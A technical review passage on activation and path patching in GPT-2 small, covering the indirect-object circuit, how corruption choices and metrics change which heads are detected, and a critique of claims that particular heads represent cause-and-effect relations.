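An ordinary patch shows a head's total effect, including whatever it changes in later heads. To find out which heads influence each other, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes the connection from one head to one chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream or another head's queries, keys or values. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store the activity from both runs.
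2. Prepare another run on the original sentence. Give the sending head its output from the version with unrelated names, and freeze every other head at its original output.
3. Carry out this run, letting the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
4. Record what the receiver would have computed from this altered input.
5. Run the original sentence once more with no frozen heads, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and measure the change in L.

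Freezing the other heads blocks any route through them. The MLPs are not frozen, so a "direct" effect in this procedure can still pass through an MLP. The effect therefore includes more than the dot product of a head's output with the difference vector for the two names would measure.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the final residual stream as the receiver, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the name movers) helped the right answer most, while 10.7 and 11.10 hurt it. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing the values of those four heads identified 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9, and tracing the keys of the induction heads identified 2.2 and 4.11. Head 0.10 appeared only when they traced the keys of the S-inhibition heads, which also identified 5.8 and 5.9.

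Path patching can separate two structures that look the same under an ordinary patch. Suppose restoring head A changes both head B and the output. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that only the second structure has a direct path from A to the output.

To learn what the S-inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues went back to ordinary patching with carefully chosen contrasts. The logit difference was 3.55 with no patch. Taking all four heads' outputs from a sentence with random names in the same arrangement lowered it only to 2.45. When the outputs came from a sentence that kept the repeated name but swapped the first two names, the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Across six such conditions, the results approximately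 follow

L ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the name information is right, unrelated or reversed. The position of the first "John" therefore matters more than the name itself. The duplicate token and induction heads seem to supply this position. Altering the position information in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop that came from altering the S-inhibition heads, while altering the name caused less than 8%.

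The model needs these heads to name the person who receives the drink, but much of the information they pass on is a word's position in the sentence. Similarly, a head that matters for "because" sentences could be passing on the position of a clause rather than its meaning.

### Noise, word swaps and missed heads

Zhang and Nanda used the circuit to test how much the details of patching matter. They restored the clean output of each head, at all positions, in 500 corrupted prompts. One method of corruption replaced the second "John" with "Mary". The other added strong random noise to the vector for the second "John". They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. The table shows how many heads of each class they detected, leaving out the fuzzy and backup heads.

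| Corruption and measure | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap, divergence | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, divergence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

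Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run's predictions. Every detected head belongs to the published circuit, so the method produced no obvious false alarms. But it missed heads 9.6 and 10.0 in all six versions. An experimenter who relied on this test would conclude that head 10.0 is unimportant to the task, even though it is one of the three main name movers.

The choice of corrupted word largely explains this result. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names and left the second "John" alone, five of the six combinations detected all three name movers, and the other, the word swap with probability, detected only 9.9. But no combination detected an S-inhibition head. Changing the second "John" changes which name is repeated, while changing the first two names changes the names that the name movers copy. The detection rule may also contribute, because a few very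 large effects increase the standard deviation and can leave moderate effects below the threshold.

Noise also gave head 0.10's effect the wrong sign. Restoring the head's clean output made the model worse as measured by probability or divergence, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps. The effect on the logit difference was also negative, but too small to count as a detection. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the noise disrupts 0.10 because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy vector directly. Its attention to the first "John" did largely disappear under noise. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the patched run gives the head its clean output. The later layers did worse with that output than with the disrupted one, so their response to it must also have changed.

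There is some evidence that attention heads respond abnormally to noise. In clean runs, the name movers give the right name an average attention of 0.58. After a word swap, they show the same pattern with the roles of the names exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads brings the normalised score to 1.04 after a swap, but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend word swaps where suitable words exist.

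With the logit difference, the two corruptions give different results for only one head in the table, 3.0. They differed more on another task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Each corruption identified five helpful heads by logit difference, and three of these were the same. Noise also identified three harmful heads that the swap did not. One of these, 6.1, counted as helpful when the measure was probability.

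Probability is also limited as a measure because it cannot fall below zero. After the word swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was a fall of 0.027, so head 11.10, which caused a fall of 0.022, went undetected. With three unrelated names, the right name started at a probability of 0.0005. Probability then detected neither negative name mover, but the logit difference could still detect them.

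The logit difference can also mislead when a patch disrupts the model and makes all its predictions less certain. A corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong name, say with L at −3. Such a patch could raise L to −1 without giving the right name any real support. If L is 3 in the clean run, the score would be 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two names' logits or log-probabilities separately. They also recommend computing several measures, which takes little extra computation once the runs are done. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

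A word swap keeps both sentences natural, but the patched run still mixes activity from the two, a combination that may not occur in any single sentence. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments are much more extreme and multiply a feature's activity by up to 15. Methods that warn of misleading interventions have lacked known cases to be tested on. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates such cases by adding pathways to a real model that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, and it scores methods on how well they detect the misleading interventions.

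### Re-tests of the two directions

Zhang and Nanda tested only the restoring direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both directions for every head of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted sentence had three unrelated names. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.509. Head 9.9 had the largest effect of any head when restored, 2.575, but corrupting it in a clean run had an effect of only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. The interaction is the second effect minus the first, −2.281. It is negative because the head contributes much less when the rest of the model is processing the clean sentence, as it would in an OR arrangement.

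The restoring direction failed for the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. All nine ranked among the 26 most important heads when each was corrupted in a clean run. Restoring them one at a time had almost no effect, and only head 5.5 made the top 26, at rank 19. The corrupted sentence contains no repeated name, so the later heads can do little with a restored signal about repetition.

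When the corrupted sentence swapped the two names instead, the correlation rose to 0.919, as the bound on the interaction would suggest. But all four induction heads then fell outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, including 5.5, which had ranked second with unrelated names. This makes sense if the swap exchanges the names throughout the sentence, because the repeated name then stays in the same position, and these heads mainly pass on position. So a very close contrast makes the two directions agree, but it can do so by hiding heads that matter. The agreement also may not carry over to other models, since the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

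Chen and colleagues use the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify connections between components. A connection that matters only under noising belongs to an AND, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR, and one that matters under both belongs to a sum. They tried this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Removing one connection of an AND did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one connection of an OR did little damage. The AND connections tended to come from components with different functions, and the OR connections almost always came from components with the same function.

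The method needs lists of similar length from the two directions, or it will put some connections in the wrong category. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than circuits from noising alone, although they left out fewer of the components the model uses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that a head's own interaction is too coarse to identify its role. The duplicate token heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, but the underlying pairwise interactions have opposite signs. Corrupting an S-inhibition head makes the duplicate token heads matter less and reduces the harm done by the negative name movers.

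A separate problem arises when researchers combine the effects of single heads into an account of a whole circuit. Doing so assumes that a head's effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one head at a time can miss such a dependence. Suppose head A produces a number a, head B normally recomputes so that b = a, and both are 0 in the clean run. Let the output include the term

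a × (b − a)

Patching A to 1 makes B recompute to 1, so the term is 1 × 0 = 0. Patching B to 1 leaves A at 0, so the term is again 0. But if the experimenter sets A to 1 and B to 2, the term is 1, which no patch of one head alone could have revealed.

Their remedy is to run the missing combinations and calculate the same kind of four-part difference as above, with one earlier head in place of the rest of the model. Kadu and colleagues did this for 12 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, although single combinations could differ by more. A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, again found small changes. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most control values were too close to the computation's numerical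 error, so Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

This does not contradict the large interaction for head 9.9. Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the sentence for every part of the model except 9.9, including the other heads that promote names, while Kadu and colleagues changed only one earlier head. Kadu and colleagues also fixed the name mover's output directly, so they did not test the main role of S-inhibition heads in the circuit, which is to change what a name mover attends to and writes.

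Patching one head at a time could not have established that the interaction was small. Kadu and colleagues fitted a flexible model to the results of single-head patches and used it to predict the four-part difference. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction.

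## The evidence from "because" and "so" sentences

The most direct evidence that particular heads of GPT-2 small respond to cause and effect comes from Lee and colleagues (2024), who applied activation patching to sentences about causes and their effects. They assume that a word like "because" first signals to readers that an explanation may follow, and that readers then check whether the two events fit together. They looked for the first step in the model's attention patterns and for the second by patching. They conclude that the first two or three layers respond to syntax, while a few late heads respond mainly to meaning. The data don't fully support either conclusion, but the patching did identify heads that deserve closer study.

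### Attention from one clause to the other

For the attention analysis, Lee and colleagues generated sentences from templates, such as "Alice went to the craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts". They then computed two proportions for every head. Let d be the position of the connective, and let α(i, j) be the attention that token i gives to token j. The paper defines

P_d = Σⱼ α(d, j) / Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j)

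P_c = Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j) / Σᵢ Σⱼ α(i, j)

In both numerators, j runs over the tokens of the cause. In the numerator of P_c, i runs over the tokens of the effect. The denominators sum over every token in the sentence. P_d should measure how much attention the connective receives, and P_c how much attention passes between the cause and effect phrases.

The printed formulas do not quite measure this. The paper defines α as the attention weights multiplied by the value matrix, which would make it part of the head's output. This is probably a slip, since α refers to attention throughout the text. The numerator of P_d also sums the attention the connective gives rather than the attention it receives. In a "because" sentence, both numerators would be zero for every head, since neither the effect nor the connective can attend to a cause that comes later. The reported values are not all zero, so P_c presumably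 measures attention from the later phrase to the earlier one, whichever is the cause.

Heads with a high P_d appeared in many layers, with somewhat more in the early ones. Heads with a high P_c were mostly in the first two or three layers. *Locating Causal Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, du Toit's project for a course on AI safety, repeated both measurements on GPT-2 medium, large and XL and again found the early layers most active.

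To interpret P_c, one needs to know what a head would score if it ignored the words altogether. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it. In "John had to pack because he is going to the", four tokens precede the connective and five follow it. The five later tokens are at positions 6 to 10, and the token at position i gives each available token a weight of 1/i. It therefore gives the first phrase 4/i in total. The weights at each of the ten positions sum to one, so the denominator is 10, and

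P_c = (4/6 + 4/7 + 4/8 + 4/9 + 4/10) / 10 ≈ 2.58 / 10 ≈ 0.26

The highest possible score is 0.5, which requires all five later tokens to put all their attention on the first phrase. A head that ignores the words can therefore reach about half the maximum. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 0, though it is no less sensitive to cause and effect than the head that scores 0.26.

Heads of this kind are common in early layers. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured how much each head's attention in GPT-2 small varied from one Wikipedia sentence to another. In many heads in the first layers, attention depended much more on position than on content. One head in layer 0 spread its attention roughly evenly over all the previous tokens. We would therefore expect a high P_c in the first layers even if no head there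 distinguished a cause from anything else.

A fair test would compare "because" sentences with similar sentences that use another connective. Lee and colleagues list such sentences, with "and", "while" or "but", but report no results for them. Some would also be poor controls because they differ in length from the sentences they are paired with. One template is "Alice went to [location] because she wanted to [verb] [object]", and its counterpart is "Alice went to [location] and she [verb] [object]". If each slot holds one token, the first has five tokens after the connective and the second has three. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score 0.26 on the first and 0.22 on the second, so it would appear to respond more strongly to "because". Another pair avoids this problem by changing only "so" to "but" in "Bob and Chris got work to do so they are [adjective] to [verb]".

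### How the start of the text changes the comparison between layers

GPT-2's heads also attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. Vig and Belinkov found that it received 57% of all attention on average, and over 97% in some heads, but little in the initial layers. They suggest that heads attend to it by default when nothing elsewhere is relevant. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a 60-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design. The share of cases in which the first token received the most attention was low in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end.

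The effect on P_c depends on how the experimenter treats this token. Suppose a special marker comes before "John", and the attention it receives counts in the denominator but not in the numerator. A head that gives the marker 57% of its attention and spreads the rest evenly would score about 0.43 × 0.26, or 0.11. A head that gives the marker 97% would score less than 0.01. The early layers would have the highest scores because their heads give the marker little attention.

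If there is no marker, "John" is the first token and belongs to the first phrase. A head that puts all its attention on "John" would then score 0.5, the maximum, and the middle layers would probably score highest. Excluding attention to the marker from both the numerator and the denominator brings the score of the head that gives the marker 57% of its attention back to 0.26. The same insensitivity to meaning can therefore produce scores that fall, rise or stay level from the early layers to the middle ones.

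Lee and colleagues found that scores fall after the early layers, as they would if the marker counted only in the denominator. Their patching plots do show a marker at the start of each sentence. They say that their analysis follows Vig and Belinkov, though they wrongly describe that study as being about BERT. Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token, but Lee and colleagues do not say whether they did the same.

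Whether the first token is excluded could matter a lot. When Vig and Belinkov excluded it, they found that attention spanned the longest distances in the deepest layers. Attention between clauses has to span some distance, so we might expect plenty of it in late layers too. Du Toit found the same early concentration in larger models, but this does not resolve the problem, because word order and the start token would affect those models too.

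Even if a corrected P_c were higher after "because" than after "but", it would show only a correlation with the connective.

### Patching five templates

For the patching experiment, Lee and colleagues used five templates with two open slots each:

| Template | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| John had to [ACTION] because he is going to the [LOCATION] | 6,225 |
| Jane will [ACTION] it because John is getting the [OBJECT] | 7,509 |
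| Mary went to the [LOCATION] so she wants to [ACTION] | 4,843 |
| Nadia will be at the [LOCATION] so she will [ACTION] | 5,600 |
| Sarah wanted to [ACTION] so Mark decided to get the [OBJECT] | 6,755 |

Each pair has a sensible sentence and a version with one word replaced so that the two events fit together poorly. In the plots for the third template, the replaced word is the location, and the model has to predict the action. Du Toit's word pairs for this template include "store" with "shop" and "church" with "pray". A clean prompt could therefore be "Mary went to the store so she wants to", where "shop" fits. Changing "store" to "church" makes "shop" a poor continuation.

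Lee and colleagues patched each head's output at all positions and measured the effect on the logit difference. A few heads in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the effect, and 8.8, 10.0 and 11.2 stood out in most templates. The word swap leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the heads' outputs must depend on the swapped word, directly or through earlier components. This is good evidence that the heads carry information about that word to the prediction.

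Du Toit's project used the same templates and the normalised score, and restored clean activity in the corrupted run. When the scores were averaged over the templates, the main heads in GPT-2 small were 8.8, 10.0 and 10.10. Both studies therefore found 8.8 and 10.0, but they differ on the third head. This agreement supports the measurements but doesn't test the interpretation, because both studies' sentences have the same weaknesses.

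In the larger models, du Toit lists these heads:

| Model | Heads for "because" and "so" sentences |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 13.3, 19.0, and heads 14–15 of layers 20–22 |
| GPT-2 large | 25.2, 30.5, 35.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 30.5, 40.20, and heads 15–18 of layers 25–35 |

On this basis, du Toit suggests that small models concentrate the work in a few heads and larger ones distribute it, but the lists do not show a steady trend. The three heads listed for GPT-2 small are 2.1% of its 144 heads, and the three listed for GPT-2 large are 0.4% of its 720. Only the list for GPT-2 XL, which includes a whole block of heads, suggests a wider spread, and without effect sizes we cannot tell how much each head in the block contributes. Head numbers also do not correspond across models, so head 30.5 in GPT-2 large has no special connection with head 30.5 in GPT-2 XL.

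### What the word swap leaves open

Changing "store" to "church" alters the word association along with the cause-and-effect relation, so a head that carried only the association between "store" and "shop" would have a large effect in this experiment. Most of the word pairs that du Toit lists, such as "eat" with "food", "slice" with "bread" and "write" with "pen", would go together after almost any connective. Lee and colleagues introduce the patching by asking where GPT-2 works out that sandwiches are for eating and not for singing, but that is true of sandwiches whether or not the sentence describes cause and effect.

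The third template, "Mary went to the store so she wants to shop", reverses cause and effect, or at least describes an unusual case, since people normally go to a store because they want to shop. A head that tracked which event causes the other should respond differently to this sentence than to "Mary wants to shop so she went to the store", whereas a head that responded to "store" and "shop" occurring together could respond the same way to both.

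The five templates also don't provide independent confirmation. Each pairs an action with a place or an object, so a head that carries word associations should stand out in all five. Having 30,932 examples doesn't solve this, because sentences within a template differ only in two slots.

The missing comparison would be easy to run. One could swap "store" for "church" in "Mary went to the store and she wants to" and patch the same heads. If restoring head 10.0 recovers 0.3 of the logit difference with both "so" and "and", its effect does not depend on the connective. If it recovers 0.3 with "so" and 0.1 with "and", the difference of 0.2 depends on the connective and would be worth explaining. The head might still only amplify word associations after "so", and ruling that out would require the contrast with sentences that begin with "because".

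Lee and colleagues report no ablation of these heads and no matched controls, and they do not test the heads on sentences held out from selection. Their evidence therefore supports an intervention effect for a particular word swap, but not the claim that the heads specifically help represent cause and effect. The paper's analysis of the model's loss at each layer has the same limitation. When "bored" becomes "sleepy" in "we went shopping because we were bored", the loss changes, but the two words also differ in how common they are and how often they occur near "shopping".

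### Whether the heads are copying

Copying is a competing explanation for at least some of these heads, because those heads also appear in the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. Head 10.0 is a name mover there, and Wang and colleagues count both 11.2 and 10.10 as backup name movers. When the name movers are missing, head 10.10 behaves much like one of them. Head 11.2 attends more to the first mention of the repeated name and pushes the prediction towards that name, which is the wrong answer in that task. Head 8.8 is not in the circuit.

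The overlap looks striking until one counts the heads. Six of the twelve heads in layer 10 belong to the circuit, and so do three of the twelve in layer 11. If one picked a head at random from each of these layers, the probability that both belonged to the circuit would be

6/12 × 3/12 = 1/8

The calculation leaves out 8.8, which did not match. Layer 8 has two circuit heads. If one head is drawn at random from each of layers 8, 10 and 11, the probability that at least two of the three belong to the circuit is 10/48, or about one in five. For the two layer-10 heads on du Toit's list, 10.0 and 10.10, the probability that both match by chance is 6/12 × 5/11, or 0.23. If the three heads were drawn from the whole model, the probability of at least two matches would be about 0.08. But matching by layer is fairer, because heads that strongly affect the output tend to be in late layers whatever the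 task.

On numbers alone, the overlap is suggestive at most. Head 10.0 is the only name mover in its layer, so a random choice from that layer would find it one time in twelve, but someone who had seen a different result could have chosen a different class of heads and made a similar calculation. The overlap is useful because it gives a specific hypothesis about 10.0, which other experiments can support or undermine.

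Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, provide some support. They gave GPT-2 small a false statement followed by the beginning of the same statement, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could repeat "Google" from the context or recall "Apple" from its training. It favoured the word from the context in 96% of 10,000 prompts. For each head, they computed

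Δ = the head's contribution to the logit of "Google" − its contribution to the logit of "Apple"

using the head's output at the last position. Four of the heads with a strongly positive Δ were 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had strongly negative values and accounted for about 70% of all the negative contributions in the model. All of these heads attended mainly to the false word, whether they raised its score or lowered it.

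Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers from the task about Mary and John, and 10.7 and 11.10 are the negative name movers. Their roles in that task seem to be part of something broader, since "Google" is not a person's name. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 make a word from the context more likely, and 10.7 and 11.10 make it less likely. Head 10.0 also matters in the iPhone prompt, where nothing causes anything else.

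Two re-tests in 2025 supported the main finding and narrowed it. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small ranked the true word first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original statements, even without a false statement before them. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only statements that the model could complete correctly. After repairing the data, Dotsinski and colleagues again found that a small number of late heads determined the outcome.

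But the heads' influence depended on the subject matter. Ortu and colleagues had multiplied by 5 the attention that heads 10.7 and 11.10 gave to the false word, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In the re-test, the same change made true answers the majority in only three subject areas, including cars and computers. Many of the prompts about cars and computers contained the answer, since the name "Honda Aviator" includes the name of its maker. In other areas, most answers were still false, and the most influential heads were slightly different.

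Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested what heads 10.7 and 11.10 do. Ortu and colleagues had described them as supporting facts, but when the prompt contains a false statement, suppressing the copied word has the same result as supporting the truth. Campregher and colleagues separated these two explanations by putting a true statement in the prompt. Strengthening the heads could then make the correct answer less likely, so the heads suppress copying in general. Strengthening randomly chosen heads did not reproduce the pattern found with a false statement, so that pattern was not a side effect of changing attention weights.

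The data for heads 8.8 and 10.0 fit both a label based on word association and one based on cause and effect, much as the data for 10.7 and 11.10 did before this re-test. For 10.0, the contrast-set prompt in which John lives above a store would test for copying.

But copying does not fully explain the patching results. In the iPhone prompts, the favoured word is already in the text, but "shop" does not appear in "Mary went to the store so she wants to", so a copying head could promote it only through its similarity to "store". The iPhone prompts also repeat a whole sentence, which encourages copying. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 50% of the time, compared with 5% before, though the two sets of prompts were not identical. "Because" sentences do not repeat anything, so copying may be weaker there.

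Of the heads that stand out in both patching studies, 8.8 is the better candidate for a role in cause and effect. It is not in the circuit for names, and Ortu and colleagues do not mention it among their influential heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* offers a further hint. It reports that some features attributed to heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small were active on phrases about reasoning and justification. The summary doesn't connect these features with 8.8, and the same layers also had features for time, distance and specific actions. The case for 8.8 therefore depends mostly on the fact that no other role for it is known, and an association between words would still explain its effect.

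### A contrast that changes only the connective

*Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) gives stronger support for a mechanism that responds to relations between clauses, though in a larger model, GPT-2 medium. The study used pairs of prompts with the same first clause but different connectives. Each prompt includes two continuations, and the model has to choose between them. After "Bob is hungry, so", the right choice is "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", it is "the canteen is closed". A head that only copied words from the context would not favor either continuation, because both appear in both prompts. The association between "hungry" and "canteen" is not enough either, because both continuations mention the canteen.

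The original sentences come from collections in which linguists have labelled the relations between clauses. The main results cover 13 relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. Two of these, Reason and Result, concern cause and effect. In Reason, the second clause explains the first, as after "because", and in Result it describes a consequence, as after "so". A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the alternative continuations. One author checked 40 of the resulting items and found them all valid.

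GPT-2 medium could not do this task without extra training. Miao and Kan first trained it to choose between two continuations in this format. Its accuracy was then 46% on the original connectives and 58% on the changed ones. Further training on separate examples of the task itself raised both figures to 80%. The circuits they found therefore describe a model trained to choose continuations by connective. Ordinary GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 small may use their components differently.

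To find the circuits, Miao and Kan scored connections between components. A connection carries the output of one head or MLP to the input of a later one. Patching every connection separately would take a very long time, so they estimated each effect as

g ≈ (z_original − z_changed) · ∇L

Here z is the sending component's output in each of the two runs, and ∇L is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the receiving component's input in the changed run. In one dimension, if the sender's output differs by 0.2 between the runs and the logit difference rises by 3 per unit of input, the estimated effect is 0.6. Two forward runs and one backward run of the model are enough to estimate the effect of every connection. The method assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, an assumption that can fail when the change is large. Miao and Kan therefore checked the selected connections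 by patching them.

They ranked the connections by the size of their average effect and restored the highest-ranked ones in the changed run. Their measure of success, called faithfulness, is

faithfulness = logit difference after patching / logit difference of the full model on the original prompt

With about 200 connections, roughly 0.2% of the total, faithfulness averaged around 90% over the 13 relations. The same number of randomly chosen connections had almost no effect. Miao and Kan also tested the indirect-object circuit, which they had reproduced in their own model, and its faithfulness levelled off at about 50%.

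This is the best evidence so far that a model of the GPT-2 family can have components for relations between clauses that its machinery for names does not include. The gap between 90% and 50% exaggerates the difference somewhat, because faithfulness does not start at 0. In the changed run, the unpatched model prefers the other continuation, so the logit difference is negative. The fine-tuned model's average margin in favour of the right continuation was 7.07 on the original prompts and 6.59 on the changed ones. If these averages apply here, faithfulness starts at −6.59/7.07, or about −93%. A faithfulness of 50% then corresponds to a normalised patching score of

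(0.50 × 7.07 + 6.59) / (7.07 + 6.59) ≈ 0.74

and a faithfulness of 90% to a score of about 0.95. The circuit for names would thus bring about three quarters of the shift from one continuation to the other, and the circuits for relations nearly all of it. Components that matter for names may therefore do much of the work here too, perhaps because any task with two candidates in the prompt requires selecting one and promoting it.

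### The results for Reason and Result

Miao and Kan show the results for single relations as curves and note that faithfulness was lower for Reason and Result, the two relations closest to cause and effect, than for the others. The indirect-object circuit did much worse than the relation circuits on both, so the difference between the circuits extends to "because" and "so". The difference was also large for the two contrast relations, signalled by "however" and "by comparison", but it disappeared for relations signalled by "and" and "in other words". The extra components seem to help with connectives that constrain what can follow, whether or not the constraint concerns a cause.

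The overlap between circuits supports the same conclusion. The circuits for Reason and Result contain 1,000 connections each, and merging them left 564, evidently the ones that both contain. Merging the circuits for the two relations of contrast left 568, and merging those for "then" and "previously" left 575. If the model had a part dedicated to cause and effect, we might expect Reason and Result to share more connections than other pairs of related relations, but they do not.

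For most relations, a circuit built for that relation alone did better than a merged one. For Reason and Result, the merged circuit did as well or better. Miao and Kan suggest that the specific circuits may overfit to peculiarities of the 32 examples used to find them. This would make sense if the model handles these relations poorly, because there would be less consistent signal to find. The possible overfitting is also a reason to be cautious about the details of either circuit.

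The material includes the most important contrast, which is between "because" and "so". Each Reason item has "so" among its five alternative connectives, and each Result item has "because". After "Bob is hungry", the model would have to choose a reason, such as a missed lunch, if the connective is "because", and a consequence, such as a trip to the canteen, if it is "so". Swapping the two connectives keeps the first event fixed and changes only whether the second event is its cause or its effect, unlike a swap between "store" and "church". Miao and Kan do not report these pairs separately from the pairs with "however", "for example" and other connectives.

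The model could also have learned a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to use language typical of each relation, such as negation for contrasts, specific causal events for reasons and results, and concrete details for examples. The fine-tuned model might match "however" with a continuation that contains "not", without using the first clause. Results on 65 continuations that one author wrote by hand followed a similar trend, which suggests that the findings don't depend on GPT-4o-mini's style. But a human writer might use the same cues. One could test for the shortcut by replacing "Bob is hungry" with an unrelated clause. If the model still chose the same continuation after "because", it would not be relating the two events.

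### Why a circuit of connections does not identify heads

Even if the circuits for Reason and Result capture something about cause and effect, they do not show that any single head does. Some of the connections Miao and Kan name, such as the one from MLP 3 to MLP 7, link two MLPs rather than heads. In the 24-layer model, connections that serve discourse relations but not simpler features such as negation or synonymy mostly start in layers 8 to 16 and end in layers 10 to 20. This broadly agrees with the view that later layers handle relations in meaning, but these layers make up a large part of the model.

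A head also has far more connections than a circuit of 200 connections could include. In GPT-2 small, head 10.0 can read from the starting vector, 120 earlier heads and 10 earlier MLPs, separately for its queries, keys and values, which makes 393 incoming connections. Its output can reach the queries, keys and values of the twelve heads in layer 11, two MLPs and the final residual stream, which adds 39 more. A circuit may include only a handful of these 432 connections, while ablating the head removes its contribution through all of them.

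This also limits what comparing circuits can show. The indirect-object circuit shared only about 20 connections with the circuits for discourse relations, but it could still share many heads with them, because two circuits can use the same head through different connections. For example, a head might take its query from one component when it selects a name and from another when it selects a clause. Sharing connections doesn't guarantee a shared function either. Among the 13 relations, Miao and Kan found no correlation (r = −0.007) between how many connections two circuits shared and how well one circuit worked for the other's relation. Similarly, the presence of head 10.0 in both the circuit for names and the patching results for "because" sentences cannot establish that it does the same thing in both.

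## Reading from a head's weights whether it maps a cause to its effect

Ablation and patching results depend on the sentences an experimenter chooses, but a head's weights are the same for every sentence. Multiplying the head's matrices together shows which words it would promote if it attended to a given word. In the strictest sense, a head implements a relation if, when it attends to one member of a pair, such as "rain", its value and output matrices raise the score of the other, such as "umbrella".

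### From an attended word to the words it promotes

Suppose a head puts all its attention on one position, where the vector is x. Its mixture of values is then V x, and its output is O V x. Leaving out the final scaling, the head's direct contribution to the logit of a token t is the dot product of this output with u(t), the stored vector for t. If x is simply e(s), the input vector of a token s, the contribution is

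M(s, t) = u(t) · O V e(s)

In GPT-2 small, u and e come from the same table. M has a row and a column for each of the 50,257 tokens, so it has about 2.5 billion entries. The test sorts the row for "rain" and looks up the rank of "umbrella". Ranks are more useful than raw values here because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the prediction unchanged.

A toy model with three tokens shows the steps. Let the vectors be (1, 0) for "rain", (0, 1) for "umbrella" and (−1, −1) for "bread". The head's V picks out the first entry of a vector, and its O writes that number into the second entry. When the head attends to "rain", the value is 1 and the output is (0, 1). The dot products of this output with the three token vectors are 0, 1 and −1, so "umbrella" ranks first. The full matrix is:

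| Attended token | Score of "rain" | Score of "umbrella" | Score of "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| umbrella | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bread | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The head maps "rain" to "umbrella" but not "umbrella" to "rain", so weights can encode a one-way relation. It also maps "bread" to itself, but only because of where the vector for "bread" happens to lie. One high entry is therefore weak evidence that a head maps causes to effects, and a test needs many word pairs.

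A late head in a real model never receives a raw token vector, so researchers usually correct for this by passing the token's vector through the first MLP before applying the head's matrices.

Wang and colleagues used a test of this kind to check whether the name mover heads copy names in general. They took the vector at each name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's matrices and the token table, and counted how often the same name was among the top five tokens. This share, the copy score, was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the matrices, the negative name movers scored 98% and an average head 12%. A random ranking would put the name in the top five only about 0.01% of the time, so a head can score far above chance without being unusual, and it is fairer to compare it with other heads.

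### Head 9.1 and the next day of the week

Head 9.1 is the clearest case in GPT-2 small of a head that maps a word to a different, related word. Gould, Ho and colleagues studied the prompt "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and its counterparts for the other six days. They converted each head's output at the last position directly into token scores. Only head 9.1 ranked the right day above the other six on every prompt. Head 10.3 mostly copied the day already in the prompt.

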